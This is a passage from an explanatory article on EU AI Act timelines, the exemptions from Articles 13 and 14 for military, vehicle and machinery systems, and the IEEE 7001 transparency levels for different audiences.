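| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts | 2 August 2028 |
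| Systems already in use before those dates | Only if their design changes significantly |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further delay, because the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear.

Articles 13 and 14 also leave out many of the machines that have caused the best-documented accidents. *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts products covered by certain other EU laws from most of the Act. The site's list of those laws includes the ones on motor vehicles, and the 2026 regulation added industrial machinery. Articles 13 and 14 therefore do not apply directly to a self-driving car or a factory robot, though the laws on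 those products may impose similar requirements.

Engineers can follow a voluntary standard, IEEE 7001, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It defines measurable, testable levels of transparency from 0 to 5, with separate levels for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. Separate levels are useful because an investigator needs a detailed log that would distract a driver. But the levels describe the information a system provides, so a system could reach a high level while its users still accepted most of its mistakes.
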